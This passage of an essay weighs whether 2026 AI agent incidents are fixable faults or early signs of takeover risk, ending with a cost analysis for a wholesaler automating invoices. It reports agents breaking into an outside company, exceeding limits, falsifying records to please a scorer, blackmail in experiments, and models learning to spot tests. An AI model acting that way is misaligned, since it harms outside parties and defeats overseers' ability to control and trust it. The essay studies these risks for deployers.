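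Outside checks of these ratings are still limited. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that an earlier "very low" verdict went beyond the evidence, partly because AI models very similar to the one under test did much of the judging. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's argument on METR's behalf in October. They call their review relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the reasoning but couldn't check the facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

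The rating also covers only catastrophes. An agent could ruin the wholesaler's relationship with its best supplier without making any difference to it.

### Faults to fix, or early signs

An engineer could read the 2026 incidents as a list of faults with known remedies. The agents had impossible tasks, false information or vague limits, and their developers had failed to isolate them. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Of the three Claude models involved, only the newest stopped once it recognised a real target, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's tests now include impossible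 tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

Christiano's account of influence-seeking predicts the same record of visible failures followed by repairs. Developers who train a model on last summer's incidents may teach it to respect limits, or to recognize when those limits are being tested. The model could score well on the new tests in either case. The Hugging Face agents had also already begun to coordinate, gain access and falsify records, all skills a takeover would require.

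The evidence so far supports the engineer's view of the agents' motives. In every real break-in that investigators have explained, the agents were trying to complete a task or get a good score, and nobody has shown that any agent was pursuing power for its own sake. The blackmail experiments come closest to showing this, but Anthropic chose the setting and gave the models few alternatives.

In one of Christiano's stories, AI-run factories seize control only to keep their reports good. The Hugging Face agents behaved more like those factories than like AIs secretly planning to rebel. They broke into an outside company to deceive a scorer that didn't exist. More capable agents with the same motive could be dangerous even if they never wanted power for any other reason.

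Better evidence would come from cases where agents don't suspect a test and could gain access or independence only by doing worse at their task. If they consistently passed up the chance, the engineer's reading would be much stronger. The other reading would be much stronger if new models took the chance more often, or if misbehaviour shifted to areas the latest tests didn't cover. Investigators also need to trace how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood Research excluded that work.

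### What it means for a firm at stage 2

Most firms don't ask their agents to hack anything, and ordinary products have safeguards that the test versions lacked. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, concludes that two disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The evidence most relevant to office work is how agents behave when they can't finish a task within the rules.

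The wholesaler's clerk deals with such cases at stage 2, but an agent gets them first at stage 3. Suppose agents handle 10,000 invoices a month and 200 can't be settled within the rules, perhaps because a delivery note is lost and the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. If an agent breaks a rule in 5 percent of those cases, there will be 10 violations a month.

If these are faults that engineers can fix, the firm can go ahead once it has fixed them. It should state the limits clearly, enforce them in the payment system as well as in the instructions, and let agents hand back any invoice they can't settle. At $3 each, the clerk's work on 200 returned invoices would cost $600 a month. A manager under pressure to cut costs might then score agents on how few invoices they return. That would recreate the conditions of OpenAI's test, with impossible tasks and a score that gives no credit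 for admitting that they are impossible.

If the incidents are early signs of something worse, these precautions are still useful, but they can't show that it is safe to continue. A firm that took this view would keep enough clerks practiced at running the accounts without agents. It would store the records where agents can't alter them, limit which agents can communicate, and give every agent an easy way to alert a person. It would put off automating any process in which a single bad month could destroy the business.

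In the earlier invoice example, agents saved about $2.80 per invoice, so postponing stage 3 would cost the wholesaler $28,000 a month. If a serious betrayal by its agents would cost it $5 million, waiting saves money only if the chance of one is above 0.56 percent a month. Nobody can estimate that chance well, and most finance directors would probably guess that it is lower and go ahead with stage 3. But the $5 million covers only the wholesaler's own loss. If thousands of firms use agents built on the same few models, those agents could all fail in the same month, and no firm has a reason to include the others' losses in its calculation.
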